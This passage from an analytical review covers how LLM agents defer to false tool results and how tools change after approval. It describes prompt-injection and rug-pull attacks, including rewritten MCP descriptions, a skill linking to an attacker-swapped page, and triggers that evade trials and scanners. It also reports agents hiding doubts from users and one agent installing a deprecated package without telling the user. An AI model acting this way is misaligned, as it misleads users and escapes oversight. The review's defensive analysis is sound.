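More capable models did somewhat better. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 of the search questions. Their adoption rates ranged from 48.9% to 59.3% and their override rates from 33.3% to 40.0%. The individual figures are imprecise because there were so few questions. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 13.6% to 54.5%. The test did not include newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.

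Opus 4.8 adopted the plausible falsehoods in 49.2% of cases, although it had resisted nearly all the hidden instructions in Gray Swan's test. The tests measure different things, but a model can evidently be good at ignoring instructions from an untrusted source and still accept false data from one.

Smaller models deferred even more. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 542 factual questions. When the tool returned a wrong answer, four models trained to follow instructions kept their own correct answer in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases. A model with 70 billion parameters did so in 21%. When the model and the tool were both wrong, the four smaller models repeated the tool's answer about 80% of the time, so they were following the tool whether or not it was right.

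Deferring to a tool can do harm even when the tool is not faulty. In *When the Tool Decides*, Wang and Vemuri (2026) gave agents a graph neural network, a program that classifies items by their links to other items. Agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters agreed with it at least 96% of the time. Agreeing hurt the larger agent more, because it had better ways of reaching an answer and did not use them.

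Models defer to tool results more in some settings than in others. In *ToolGate* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about images, a wrong tool result overturned a correct answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). That figure is rough because two runs of the automatic labelling disagreed on 35% of the examples.

### Doubts that do not reach the user

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Yang and colleagues read this reasoning in cases where the agent had adopted a plausible falsehood. In the arithmetic test, two Qwen models had noted a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of these cases and had mentioned the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%, but they still gave the user the false number. One model never warned the user, and the other did so in 6.9% of cases.

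The label "conflict" also covered remarks about rounding and formatting, so it overstates how often the models suspected a false value. Their mentions of the correct value are stronger evidence of suspicion. The GPT models showed much less doubt, but their provider releases only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit it.

Across all models, 4.2% of answers that adopted a falsehood in search or arithmetic came with a warning. Most came from Muse Glimmer, and without it the share was 1.5%. Varlamov and colleagues had people check 120 responses to incorrect tool results and found that none mentioned the disagreement. A user who read "the tool gives 35°C, which seems high" could check the temperature another way. Without that remark, the user sees the same confident answer as if the reading were correct.

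### When no tool would be better

Even if bad data lowers an agent's accuracy, the agent might still do better with the tool than without it. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents whose tool calls returned correct results, misleading results or no evidence. Everything else stayed the same, including the prompt and the number of steps allowed.

One test used questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages. Answers were graded by F1, which measures how much their wording overlaps with the right answer, and 100 is a perfect match. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with correct results, 22.3 with none and 4.7 with misleading ones. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8. In a small trial with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of problems with correct results, 52% with none and 14% when the calculator gave wrong answers.

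In the main comparison, the misleading results were paragraphs from the wrong pages. GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, so its score may have collapsed largely because it kept searching in vain until it ran out of steps. But the agents also did badly when the wrong pages were on related topics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still well below its score with no evidence. When only the first search returned misleading results and later ones returned correct pages, it recovered to 39.1. A provider that controls every answer can therefore do much more damage than one that gets a single answer wrong.

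Errors also combine when an agent uses several tools. Yang and colleagues set 54 problems in which the agent had to look up a literary fact, find the matching number in a table and do a calculation with it. Average accuracy was above 98% when the tools returned correct results. It fell to between 20% and 26% when both the lookup and the calculation returned plausible errors.

### Tools that behave well at first

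An agent might protect itself by trying out an unfamiliar tool before relying on it. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines tools that defeat this precaution by giving sensible answers during the trial and doing harm only when the agent's final call meets a hidden condition. Jia Tan's years of good work on XZ Utils earned trust in much the same way, but an agent's trial of a tool lasts only a few calls.

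Their benchmark, Trust-Bench, has 1,970 episodes. In one, a search tool becomes harmful if the agent uses it to export results with cross-checking turned off. A matching harmless episode has the same tool with its safety settings left on. A defence sees three trial calls and the proposed final call, and must accept or reject it. Its score, which cannot fall below zero, is

100 − 2 × (percentage of harmful calls accepted) − 1.5 × (percentage of harmless calls rejected)

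The best defence was a language model trained on structured summaries of the trial calls and the final call. It accepted 4.2% of harmful calls and rejected 5.0% of harmless ones, for an average score of 84.2. On unfamiliar tools it scored 56.9, mainly because it rejected a quarter of the harmless calls.

Two existing safeguards, ToolShield and GuardAgent, accepted every harmful call and scored zero. GPT-5.4, used as a judge without special training, also scored zero, but because it rejected about 80% of the harmless calls. On the unfamiliar tools, however, ToolShield scored 43.3.

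The trained defence relied on clues from the trial, such as warnings or mismatched identifiers. In one example from Yan and colleagues, two of the three trial calls had already reported a changed checksum. A careful attacker would try to leave no such clues, and the benchmark does not include attackers who adapt to the defence.

### The same false number in a fixed program

A fixed program would also accept 35°C, and engineers had to deal with wrong readings long before language models existed. A language model changes how far the error can spread.

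A program might open a greenhouse's vents when the temperature reading passes 30°C. Its programmer can find every line that uses the reading. A false reading of 35°C opens the vents on a cool day, and the programmer can estimate what that would do to the plants. The program can reject readings above 50°C, wait until two providers agree, and close the vents after an hour regardless of the reading.

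A host program can apply the same range check to what a tool returns to a model and catch a temperature of 350. A false 35 would pass the check in both systems. But if a user has asked an agent to prepare for Saturday's lunch in the garden, the agent might move the lunch indoors, order ice, write to the guests and save a note about the heat for later conversations. No programmer could have set a sensible limit for each of these uses. A developer can restrict the agent's actions but not what it concludes from the number.

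A model can correct an error that no one anticipated, as the one in the 2024 experiment did. A fixed program without a suitable check would have printed that midlife crises happen between the ages of 1 and 60. However, this protection is unreliable, whereas a range check always returns the same result for the same number. Testing a model's protection on one tool also gives little idea of how well it will work on another. Gemini 3.7 Flash adopted 8.3% of plausible errors from the code executor and 41.1% of those from web search.

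### Instructions, labels and training

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful. Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompts of six models. "Compare" told the agent to check a result against what it already knew. "Verify" told it to try a different query or calculation if the two conflicted, and "disclose" told it to report the conflict to the user. Without these instructions, the models adopted 75.4% of plausible errors from search, 39.0% from the sub-agent and 40.2% from the code executor. The table shows how each instruction changed these rates in percentage points, with the change in accuracy on correct results in brackets.

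| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare | −5.3 (−3.3) | −9.8 (−4.5) | −9.0 (+0.2) |
| Verify | −4.0 (−0.1) | −4.0 (+1.8) | −9.8 (+0.1) |
| Disclose | −2.9 (−0.9) | −1.0 (−1.8) | −1.6 (+0.1) |

"Verify" offered the best balance because it reduced adoption of false results without making agents doubt correct ones. Agents still adopted most of the false search results, but verification was unlikely to help in this test because a follow-up search returned the same falsehood. An agent that depends on a single dishonest provider has the same problem. An agent with access to an independent source might do much better, as Qwen2.5-7B's recovery after a single misleading search suggests.

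Zhang and colleagues tried a check that sent the tool the same query twice and discarded the result if the two answers differed too much. With Qwen2.5-7B, it let no corrupted result through, but the agent's score rose by at most 5.9 points, and Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by up to 4.8. An agent that discards a bad result still needs an answer, and these models often couldn't answer correctly without the tool. The check also catches false answers only if they vary, so a provider that repeated the same false temperature would pass.

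Reliability labels had a small effect. When Yang and colleagues labeled false search results as having low reliability and told the models to consider the label, adoption of those results fell by 4.0 points. Without that instruction, no label made a significant difference. Yang and colleagues suggest that search providers could attach such labels. This could help when an honest provider knows which of its results are unreliable, but a dishonest provider is unlikely to label its own false results that way.

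Training had mixed effects. Yang and colleagues trained three models on pairs of responses to the same false result, one that resisted it and one that adopted it. Adoption fell by 1.1 to 4.8 points. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of successful answers raised its adoption by about 10 points, even when some of the examples showed a model resisting a false result.

Varlamov and colleagues had more success with gemma-2-9b, which after training kept its correct answers 17.0 points more often and followed correct tools 5.6 points more often. The same method made a Mistral model keep its correct answers 41.8 points more often but follow correct tools 27.6 points less often, so it had mostly learned to disregard tools.

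General distrust of tools can also cause errors. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, examined models trained to solve mathematical problems by writing and running code. In every combination of model and test they analysed, at least 15% of the errors occurred because the model ignored a correct result in favour of its own faulty reasoning. They improved average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points by telling the model to trust a result if it had been confident in the code it wrote, and to reconsider otherwise. This works when the code executor returns the true output, but a model's confidence in its code is no evidence that a third party has done so.

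Yang and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three models as they processed results from the code executor. A simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish true results from false ones almost perfectly, even though the models had accepted both. The researchers then altered the activity to make the models less likely to accept results. A mild alteration lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy on corrupted results from 23% to 29%, but the strongest cut its accuracy on correct results from 100% to 10%. The models could also solve most of these arithmetic problems unaided, so they had something to compare the results with. A model with no other information about the weather in Paris has no such basis for doubting a reported temperature of 35°C.

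## Does a tool stay the same after it has been approved?

A tool can change after it has been approved. A user who approves a weather tool in March knows, at best, what it did then. By June, its provider may have sold the business, rewritten the tool's description or lost control of the server. The March review is still accurate for the version the reviewer saw, but it can't be relied on for a different version.

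A developer who pinned a library in March still has the same code in June. With a remote tool, the user has no file to pin. A host program can hash the tool's description to detect changes, because it receives the whole text. Hashing the tool's results would be pointless, because results such as weather reports are supposed to change.

Security researchers call a harmful change to a tool after approval a "rug pull". Shen and colleagues list several forms. A provider can replace a description after an audit, send requests to a different server, put a backdoor behind an unchanged interface, or make a series of small changes, none alarming by itself. One of the server's dependencies can also become malicious. Most of these are old problems for anyone who uses a web API. Replacing a description is a new problem, because rewriting the documentation of an ordinary web API has no effect on programs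 that already use it.

### Approvals that outlive what the user approved

A host program gets a server's list of tools by sending a `tools/list` request, which it can repeat at any time. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes a test with a server built on a standard MCP software kit. A tool named `list_dir` had a harmless description when the user approved it. When the host requested the list again in the same session, the server returned a description with hidden instructions, and nothing in the protocol signalled a change.

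According to Model Context Protocol, the version of MCP announced in July 2026 adds a lifetime to each tool list so that hosts can keep a copy and send fewer requests. The lifetime affects how soon a host receives a new description, but to protect its user, the host still has to compare the new text with the old.

According to the security vendor PolicyLayer, Invariant Labs demonstrated a delayed attack of this kind in April 2025. Its server offered a tool that returned a fact of the day. The second time the server started, it gave the tool a new description that told the agent to use a separate, legitimate WhatsApp tool to forward the user's chat history to the attacker. The test used Cursor, but the attack should work on any host that remembers approvals and doesn't check for changes.

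In 2025, researchers at Check Point found a flaw in Cursor known as MCPoison. Practical DevSecOps' *What is a Rug Pull Attack in MCP?* explains that Cursor went on trusting an approved configuration entry after somebody had replaced the command inside it. The approval was tied to the entry's name, which, like a floating tag, can stay the same while what it refers to changes.

Someone else can even take over a tool without any action by its provider. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the security company OX Security analysed more than 15,000 MCP servers and found that over 2% of the hostnames no longer led to a server. Some of these hostnames were available to buy. A buyer could start answering requests from every agent that still had the old address, and the server's registry entry would look the same.

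### AIR's experiment

In June 2026 the security company AIR published an experiment in which agents' behaviour changed even though the files in a skill did not. This happened although a skill ought to be easier to pin than a remote tool, because it is a folder of files.

AIR's skill, `brand-landingpage`, offered to interview users about their brand and build them a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, examined the file, which was still on GitHub in September, and found no malicious line. The setup instructions told the agent to consult the Stitch documentation online, treat it as "the ground truth", install the Stitch software if it was missing, and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe observes that an honest author would give the same instructions for a new product. The only problem was the address, which belonged to AIR even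 though its domain name included "stitch".

AIR then submitted the skill to a GitHub collection that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which are the site's public marks of approval. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and the skill then appeared with the collection's star count. AIR also bought an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

At this stage the link led to Google's genuine documentation. Every scanner that AIR tried, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA, rated the skill safe, according to The Hacker News. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), dated 23 April and still public, rates the skill "SAFE". It mentions the link but describes AIR's site as "the vendor's domain" and the installation as a standard procedure. This scanner was therefore already wrong about who owned the page, in addition to missing the later change to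 it.

Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page. The new version contained instructions for agents to download and run a script, which sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. A hash taken during the original review would still have matched the skill's files.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, but nobody else has confirmed that count. AIR was preparing to launch a managed marketplace for skills and advertised it at the end of its report. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* repeats the figure, but Sequoia is an investor in the company. There is better evidence for the method. The security company Trail of Bits had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier, and Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that a skill which fetches outside pages is risky because those pages can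 change after someone has vetted the skill.

Ordinary software has a similar problem, because many installers download further files from the internet, and whoever controls those files can replace them. But a reviewer can find the command in the installer that downloads and runs them. AIR's skill instead linked to documentation, and the agent decided what to install after reading it. AIR could have put the documentation inside the package, where the hash would have covered it. An honest author can do this if they are willing to keep the copy up to date.

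Real attackers have used a simpler method. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that the security company Zenity Labs found copies of popular skills in a registry run by the cloud company Vercel. The attackers kept the copies harmless until they had many downloads, then added instructions to steal passwords and keys. Because the files themselves changed, a user who had kept an early version pinned would have escaped. One family of these skills had 1.7 million installations, including repeat installations, but Zenity could not say how many people the attack had harmed.

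### Kraishan's census of the MCP registry

These cases show that a tool can change after approval, but not how often this happens. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) investigated that question using the official MCP registry. In August 2026, the registry listed 21,643 servers and had 72,606 records of their published versions, dating back to September 2025. Kraishan obtained source code for 14,353 of the servers and searched it for 31 patterns, in eight classes, that suggest a weakness.

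Pattern searches raise many false alarms. To measure how many, Kraishan checked 42 findings by hand from each of the seven classes that produced any. The share that turned out to be real is the scanner's precision for that class. Multiplying the observed rate by the precision gives a corrected rate. For servers that accept requests over a network without checking who sent them, for example, 30 of the 42 findings were real:

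9.57% × 30/42 ≈ 6.83%

| Class of weakness | Observed | Precision | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts network requests without authentication | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Does not pin or verify a dependency | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Fetches outside addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| Passes a caller's credentials to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Handles passwords or keys insecurely | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
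| Takes broader access than it needs | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
| Lets outside text become a system command | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Tool poisoning | 0% | Not measured | None detected |

The scanner's overall precision was 56%. It did well when a short piece of code was enough to identify the problem, and badly when the danger depended on what the program later did with a value. It flagged 11.1% of servers for at least one high-severity weakness, and Kraishan estimates that about 7.6% actually had one. Corrected rates like this one are conservative because they don't include weaknesses the scanner missed. Kraishan inspected 120 files in which the scanner had found nothing, and two had a real problem. One person did all the labelling, so the precision figures depend on that person's judgement.

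The scanner detected no tool poisoning in any of the 14,353 servers. Kraishan calculates an upper limit of 0.027% for poisoning that the scanner's patterns could recognise. That limit looks too low, because the scanner looked for these patterns in tool descriptions, which it could extract from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. The same formula gives about 0.09% when applied only to those repositories. Either way, the crude kind of poisoning seen in demonstrations was very rare in public source code. The scan could have missed disguised instructions. Kraishan also did not run any servers, so the scan could have missed a provider that published clean code but sent agents something else.

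Kraishan compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one, checking each server's description, the packages it consists of, and the remote addresses where it runs. Of these servers, 4,547 (51.1%) had changed at least one of the three, and 40.6% had changed "silently", meaning that the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed.

Kraishan counted every rewritten description as a silent change, even a corrected spelling mistake, so "silently" sounds worse than it is. Rewritten descriptions affected 36.4% of the servers and must account for most of the silent total.

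Changes of host matter more. In the registry, 370 servers (4.2%) kept the same name but moved a remote address to a different host. A company that switches cloud providers would make this change, and so would an attacker who had taken over the company's account. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine and does not call any malicious. But the registry's data are not enough to tell a migration from a takeover, and the protocol does not notify people who have already installed the server.

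Kraishan also reports that the median time to a first change was zero days, and concludes that the typical review was out of date on the day the user made it. But the median covers only servers that changed. Publishers also often correct a new entry within hours, and someone who installs the server a month later never sees the original.

Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity weakness. Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance causes both, which seems more likely than one causing the other. Popular servers were not much safer than obscure ones, and the number of stars had almost no correlation with the number of findings (0.008, where 1 is a perfect match). After allowing for the amount of code, age and other visible features, a server with 1,000 stars had about a fifth of the odds of one with none. But popular servers tend to have more code, and more code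 came with more findings. All these features together explained little of the difference between servers. AIR's experiment gives another reason to discount stars, since its skill got them from a collection that other people had built.

None of the 72,606 version records contained a tool definition, because the registry has no place to store one. A provider can therefore rewrite all the text a model receives about its tools without the registry recording the change.

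### Bharti's 89-day study

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry over time and found less cause for concern. The study used 120 snapshots taken between 30 April and 28 July 2026, while the registry grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. For each server in each snapshot, Bharti hashed the whole registry entry, called the descriptor, and separately hashed the description alone. A different hash in a later snapshot meant that the text had changed.

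Only 11.9% of descriptors changed within 30 days, and the figure was fairly stable across three separate 30-day periods (11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%). Descriptions changed even less often, at 3.3% in 30 days. Among servers with enough snapshots to judge, 75.2% never changed in the whole period.

The daily figures would have suggested something much worse. On a typical day, 1.465% of descriptors changed. If every server had that chance of changing each day, independently of what had happened before, the share changed after *n* days would be

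1 − (1 − 0.01465)ⁿ

| Days | Predicted from the daily rate | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35.8% | 11.9% |
| 60 | 58.7% | 16.3% |
| 89 | 73.1% | 19.1% |

The prediction fails because the same servers change repeatedly. If one of 100 servers changed every day and the other 99 never did, the daily rate would be 1%, and the formula would predict that 26% had changed after a month, but the true figure would still be 1%. The registry is a milder case of this. Bharti counted 15,805 changes across 4,652 servers, and the busiest 5% of servers made 61% of the changes.

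New servers also change more often than old ones. In a group that Bharti followed from arrival, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 servers a day in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. This helps explain why about a quarter of all servers changed during the study, while the measured figure for 89 days, which comes from servers already in the registry near the start, is only 19.1%. Bharti treats the 89-day figure as a weak trend because it depends on that small early group.

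### Half of servers, or one in eight?

Kraishan's 51.1% and Bharti's 11.9% describe the same registry in the same summer, and they are compatible.

| | Kraishan | Bharti |
|---|---|---|
| Servers counted | The 8,900 with more than one published version | All servers present at the start of a 30-day period |
| Time in which a change could occur | Up to 11 months | 30 days |
| What counts as a change | A new description, package or remote address | A change to any part of the registry entry |
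| Share that changed | 51.1% | 11.9% |

Most of the gap comes from the choice of servers. Kraishan left out the majority of servers because they had published only one version, so there was nothing to compare. The 4,547 servers that changed are 21% of all 21,643. Bharti found that 24.8% changed at least once in 89 days. The two measures differ slightly, and the figures are close partly by luck, but they suggest that between a fifth and a quarter of the registry had changed.

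How likely a tool is to change soon depends on the tool. Someone who has just installed a new, frequently updated server should expect changes soon, while a server that has not changed for months will probably have the same entry next month.

Nearly all the changes were probably ordinary maintenance, and neither study identified an attack among them, so neither figure is the probability that a tool becomes dangerous. Both studies also examined only the registry entry, whose description is limited to 100 characters and helps people find a server. The model reads the tool descriptions that the running server sends, and neither Kraishan nor Bharti observed those or the results of any call. *Exposed by Design* (2026) notes that servers in use may differ substantially from their registry entries. A server among the three-quarters that Bharti found stable could have rewritten its tool descriptions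 every day without changing its registry entry. How often providers do this is unknown.

### Checking again when the text changes

An auditor who can't reread 19,000 entries might concentrate on the servers that have changed most in the past. Bharti tested this by ranking servers on their changes in the first part of the study and tracking which ones changed afterwards. For descriptions, the top 5% included only about 20% of the later-changing servers that were already registered at the time of the ranking. It included about 10% of all servers that later changed, because roughly half of those had joined the registry after the ranking. Only 5% of servers had any earlier change of description, so a longer list would have been filled almost at random.

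Bharti recommends storing a hash of the text the auditor reviewed, repeating the review whenever the hash changes, and also reviewing the whole registry at regular intervals. About 39 descriptions changed per day towards the end of the study. Reviewing the whole registry weekly would add about 2,700 reviews a day, and reviewing it monthly would add about 630.

Bharti runs a commercial scanner for this registry and so has an interest in repeated scanning, but the main measurements can be recomputed from published data. The scanner's own records, which are not public, reportedly contained 18,543 current verdicts, of which 747 (4%) applied to descriptions no longer in the registry. About half of those 747 had been wrong from the start because the scanner had worked from an old copy.

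When the user approves a tool, the host program can store a hash of its name, description and input format. Each time the server sends a new list of tools, the host can compare the hashes and block any tool that has changed until the user has seen the difference. Kraishan proposes that host programs also record each server's remote host and the hashes of its packages. Under the same proposal, the registry would keep a history of tool definitions and require fresh consent when a server moves.

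These checks would have stopped the altered `list_dir` description and the fact-of-the-day attack, but not AIR's attack, in which the changed text was on a web page outside the skill. They also would not stop a weather server that keeps its description but starts returning false temperatures or adds an instruction to its results. The checks also have to work as intended, and AIR has since claimed in *Plugin4Shell* that it could swap a trusted plugin for a malicious one despite hash pinning in four major coding agents.

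Even a perfect comparison shows only that the text has changed, not whether the change is harmful. If tool descriptions changed as often as registry entries in Bharti's study, a user with 20 servers would get about nine warnings a month, nearly all of them about harmless edits. People who see many such warnings tend to approve the next one without reading it. A host could show fewer warnings by ignoring small edits, but a single added sentence is enough for an attack.

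### Tools that never change

Refusing all changes to an approved tool also keeps out fixes. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by Glow Labs into old MCP servers that their maintainers had abandoned. Anthropic published several of them as examples and archived them in May 2025. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in these servers. One, in a server that lets an agent operate a web browser, allows an injected instruction to run any command on the user's machine. The maintainers said they would not fix it in the archived code. Glow Labs knew of no attack that had used the flaws.

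The abandoned packages it counted have been downloaded more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. Coding agents are partly responsible for these downloads. Glow Labs examined sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested one of these servers. In 98% of them, the agent appeared to have remembered the name from its training data, and in the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received a notice that it was deprecated, and installed it anyway without telling the user.

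## Can a tool's effect on a model be checked, before use or afterwards?

Before connecting a weather tool, a careful user would like to know what it will make the agent do. For a software library, the code determines what the library will do, because the rules of the programming language fix what each line does. A reviewer who reads the code is therefore looking for an answer that exists, though it can be hard to work out. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever perform a given action.

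A sentence in a tool description has no fixed effect. "Check nearby towns as well" might lead one model to make five extra calls and another to make none. The effect depends on the model, the rest of the context and chance, since most systems pick each token at random from the likely ones. A hosted model's output can vary even with this randomness set to zero. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) attributes this to rounding differences that depend on how many requests the provider processes together. A model on Shah's own machine, handling one request at a time from a fixed random seed, repeated its output exactly. Providers may also update a hosted model, and tests of the old version are then a poor guide to the new one.

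What a skill can access also depends on the program that runs it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Claude's API but with the user's full permissions in Claude Code, which has since added isolation modes. The skill format gives authors no binding way to declare what a skill needs to access, so a reviewer can't tell whether a sandbox restricts the skill tightly enough. ChatGPT's plugins were easier to judge in this respect because each came with a complete list of the operations it could perform.

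### What 300 clean tests prove

A reviewer who can't read off a tool's effect can still measure it, by running an agent with the tool many times and counting the harmful results. Suppose that each run has the same probability *p* of causing harm, independently of the others. The probability of 300 harmless runs in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

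*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the true rate of harmful results were above 1%, fewer than one in 20 such series of tests would come out clean. The true rate may be zero, but the tests can't distinguish that from 1%, which would mean about 100 harmful results in 10,000 similar calls. Lowering the bound from 1% to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, all with the same model and tool version.

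Even this modest conclusion requires the test runs to resemble later use. That is often a fair assumption about accidents, but an attacker can choose the conditions. Suppose a weather tool returns a harmful instruction only for one small town, which appears in one request in 10,000. A test of 300 ordinary requests has about a 3% chance of including that town. The attacker can wait for a request about the town, or prompt one by inviting the user to lunch there, and the harm rate for such requests might be close to 100%.

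A remote provider may also recognise the tester's account and send it only honest answers. The 300 results would then all depend on one decision by the provider, so they would not be 300 independent tests. Some tools in Yan and colleagues' benchmark exploited the same weakness by behaving well during a trial.

Testers of ordinary software also miss hidden triggers, but a reviewer can search a library's code for a trigger, such as a line that checks for a particular town's name. If a sentence from a tool does harm only under a certain condition, that condition may not be written down anywhere, and the sentence's author may not know it either.

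### Six detectors and 7,027 malicious tools

Registries cannot practically run every tool thousands of times, so they rely on automatic scanners. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, February 2026) measured how well six such scanners detect malicious code, which should be the easier part of the problem.

The researchers had language models write 1,300 malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 behaviours, such as stealing files, deleting database records or tying up the processor. A checking program ran each tool to confirm that it carried out the intended behaviour. They then inserted this code into 5,727 real tools from public catalogues. In all 130 cases they tested by hand, the altered tools still did their advertised jobs. Another 4,846 real tools, from 1,147 code repositories, served as the harmless comparison.

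The table shows averages over the 13 behaviours and over all the harmless repositories. VirusTotal, Bandit and Semgrep are general security products, and the next three are specifically for agents' tools. In the last row, a tool counts as flagged if any of the six products flagged it.

| Detector | Malicious tools missed | Real tools with malicious code missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
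| VirusTotal | 100% | Nearly 100% | 0% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 1% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

VirusTotal combines results from many antivirus engines, which mostly recognise known malware, and this code was new. Cisco's scanner detected some behaviours much better than others. Among the tools written from scratch, it caught 99 of the 100 that misused the user's credentials but none of those that inserted false records into a database.

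Combining all six gave 81.4% accuracy, the best in the study. But 86% of the test items were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored higher.

A real registry has the opposite mix. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 tools contain hidden malicious code, and the rates in the table hold for individual tools. The combined scanner would catch 92 of the 100 but also flag about 6,500 harmless tools. Cisco's scanner alone would catch 37 and flag about 60 harmless ones. People could read a list that short, but 63 malicious tools would remain in the registry.

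Some of the "harmless" tools could have been malicious. Two of the researchers read 200 of those that the combined scanner had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour. Most scanners did better on real tools with inserted code than on tools written from scratch. The researchers suggest this is because the scanners would have flagged many of the real tools even without the inserted code.

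When a provider offers only a remote API, these detectors have no code to read, so static analysis (examining code without running it) is impossible. A registry can still run the tool in an isolated environment and observe its behavior, but this has the limits of testing described above.

### Scanners that disagree

A skill may contain only instructions, so a scanner has to judge prose. In 2026, three papers each compared several scanners' verdicts on the same skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues) and *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang) studied ClawHub, the registry for an open-source agent called OpenClaw. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues) studied skills.sh.

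| | Koc and colleagues | Xiong and Zhang | Holzbauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Skills compared | 67,453 | 61,990 | 27,111 |
| Flagged by at least one scanner | 35,600 | 24,148 | 8,402 |
| Flagged by every scanner | 468 | 446 | 33 |
| Share of flagged skills on which all agreed | 1.3% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

Part of the disagreement is harmless, because the scanners look for different things. In Koc and colleagues' data, VirusTotal searched files for known malware, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector used a language model to assess what the instructions would allow an agent to do. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of all skills and VirusTotal about 8%. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that VirusTotal did, only 16% of the skills flagged by either scanner would have been flagged by both, compared with the actual figure of 9.4%.

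The registry also issues its own final verdict on each skill. VirusTotal had flagged 73% of the 206 skills that the registry judged malicious, and SkillSpector 7%. Of the 25,504 that it judged suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 13% and SkillSpector 75%. These figures don't show which scanner was right, because the final verdict came from another language model that was given the scanners' results.

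Xiong and Zhang used human judgments as a better standard of comparison. Two annotators with security experience labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their differences. They flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human review, which is a lower threshold than malice. Of the skills the annotators flagged, a scanner based on a language model caught 61%, VirusTotal 25% and static analysis 22%. After weighting the sample, Xiong and Zhang estimate that 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged also deserved review. These rates describe a pool of 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, so they may not hold for the whole registry.

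Holzbauer and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that scanners raise far too many alarms. For 2,887 cases flagged by two scanners, they had a language model compare each skill with the rest of its code repository. A skill that restarts servers, for example, is less surprising inside a project for managing servers. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. Two researchers then inspected 18 flagged repositories by hand and judged all of them benign. By the same calculation as for the 300 tests, that result is compatible with a true rate of malicious repositories as high as 15%. The model also read only short extracts from each repository, and Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

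The two conclusions are compatible because a skill can deserve review without being malicious. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files using the user's existing login session. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, but the registry rated it clean because the skill disclosed what it did. Whether such a skill is acceptable depends on what its user wants, and a scanner doesn't have that information.

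All these scanners also judge only the files present on the day of the scan, so AIR's skill could pass and turn harmful later. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* reports that in June 2026 the company got malicious skills past every scanner it tested. The company warned that an attacker can make unlimited attempts against a scanner that doesn't change.

### Finding the text that caused a call

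Suppose checks before use have failed and an agent has forwarded a user's email to a stranger. The host program's log contains the call, with the time, the tool's name and the stranger's address, but it doesn't show why the model made the call. The context might have held the user's request, 20 tool descriptions, a dozen earlier results and some saved notes, and any one or combination of these could have caused it.

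Shah describes a customer-support agent that reads a message containing a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call stands out in the log, but the agent made the decision a step earlier. Asking another language model to read the log and identify the step at fault works badly. Shah cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best method picked the right step about 14% of the time, though newer models may do better.

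The log may also be wrong about the call itself. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended* (2026) deals with calls whose text changes between the model and the tool. An investigator with a record from only one end would blame the wrong component.

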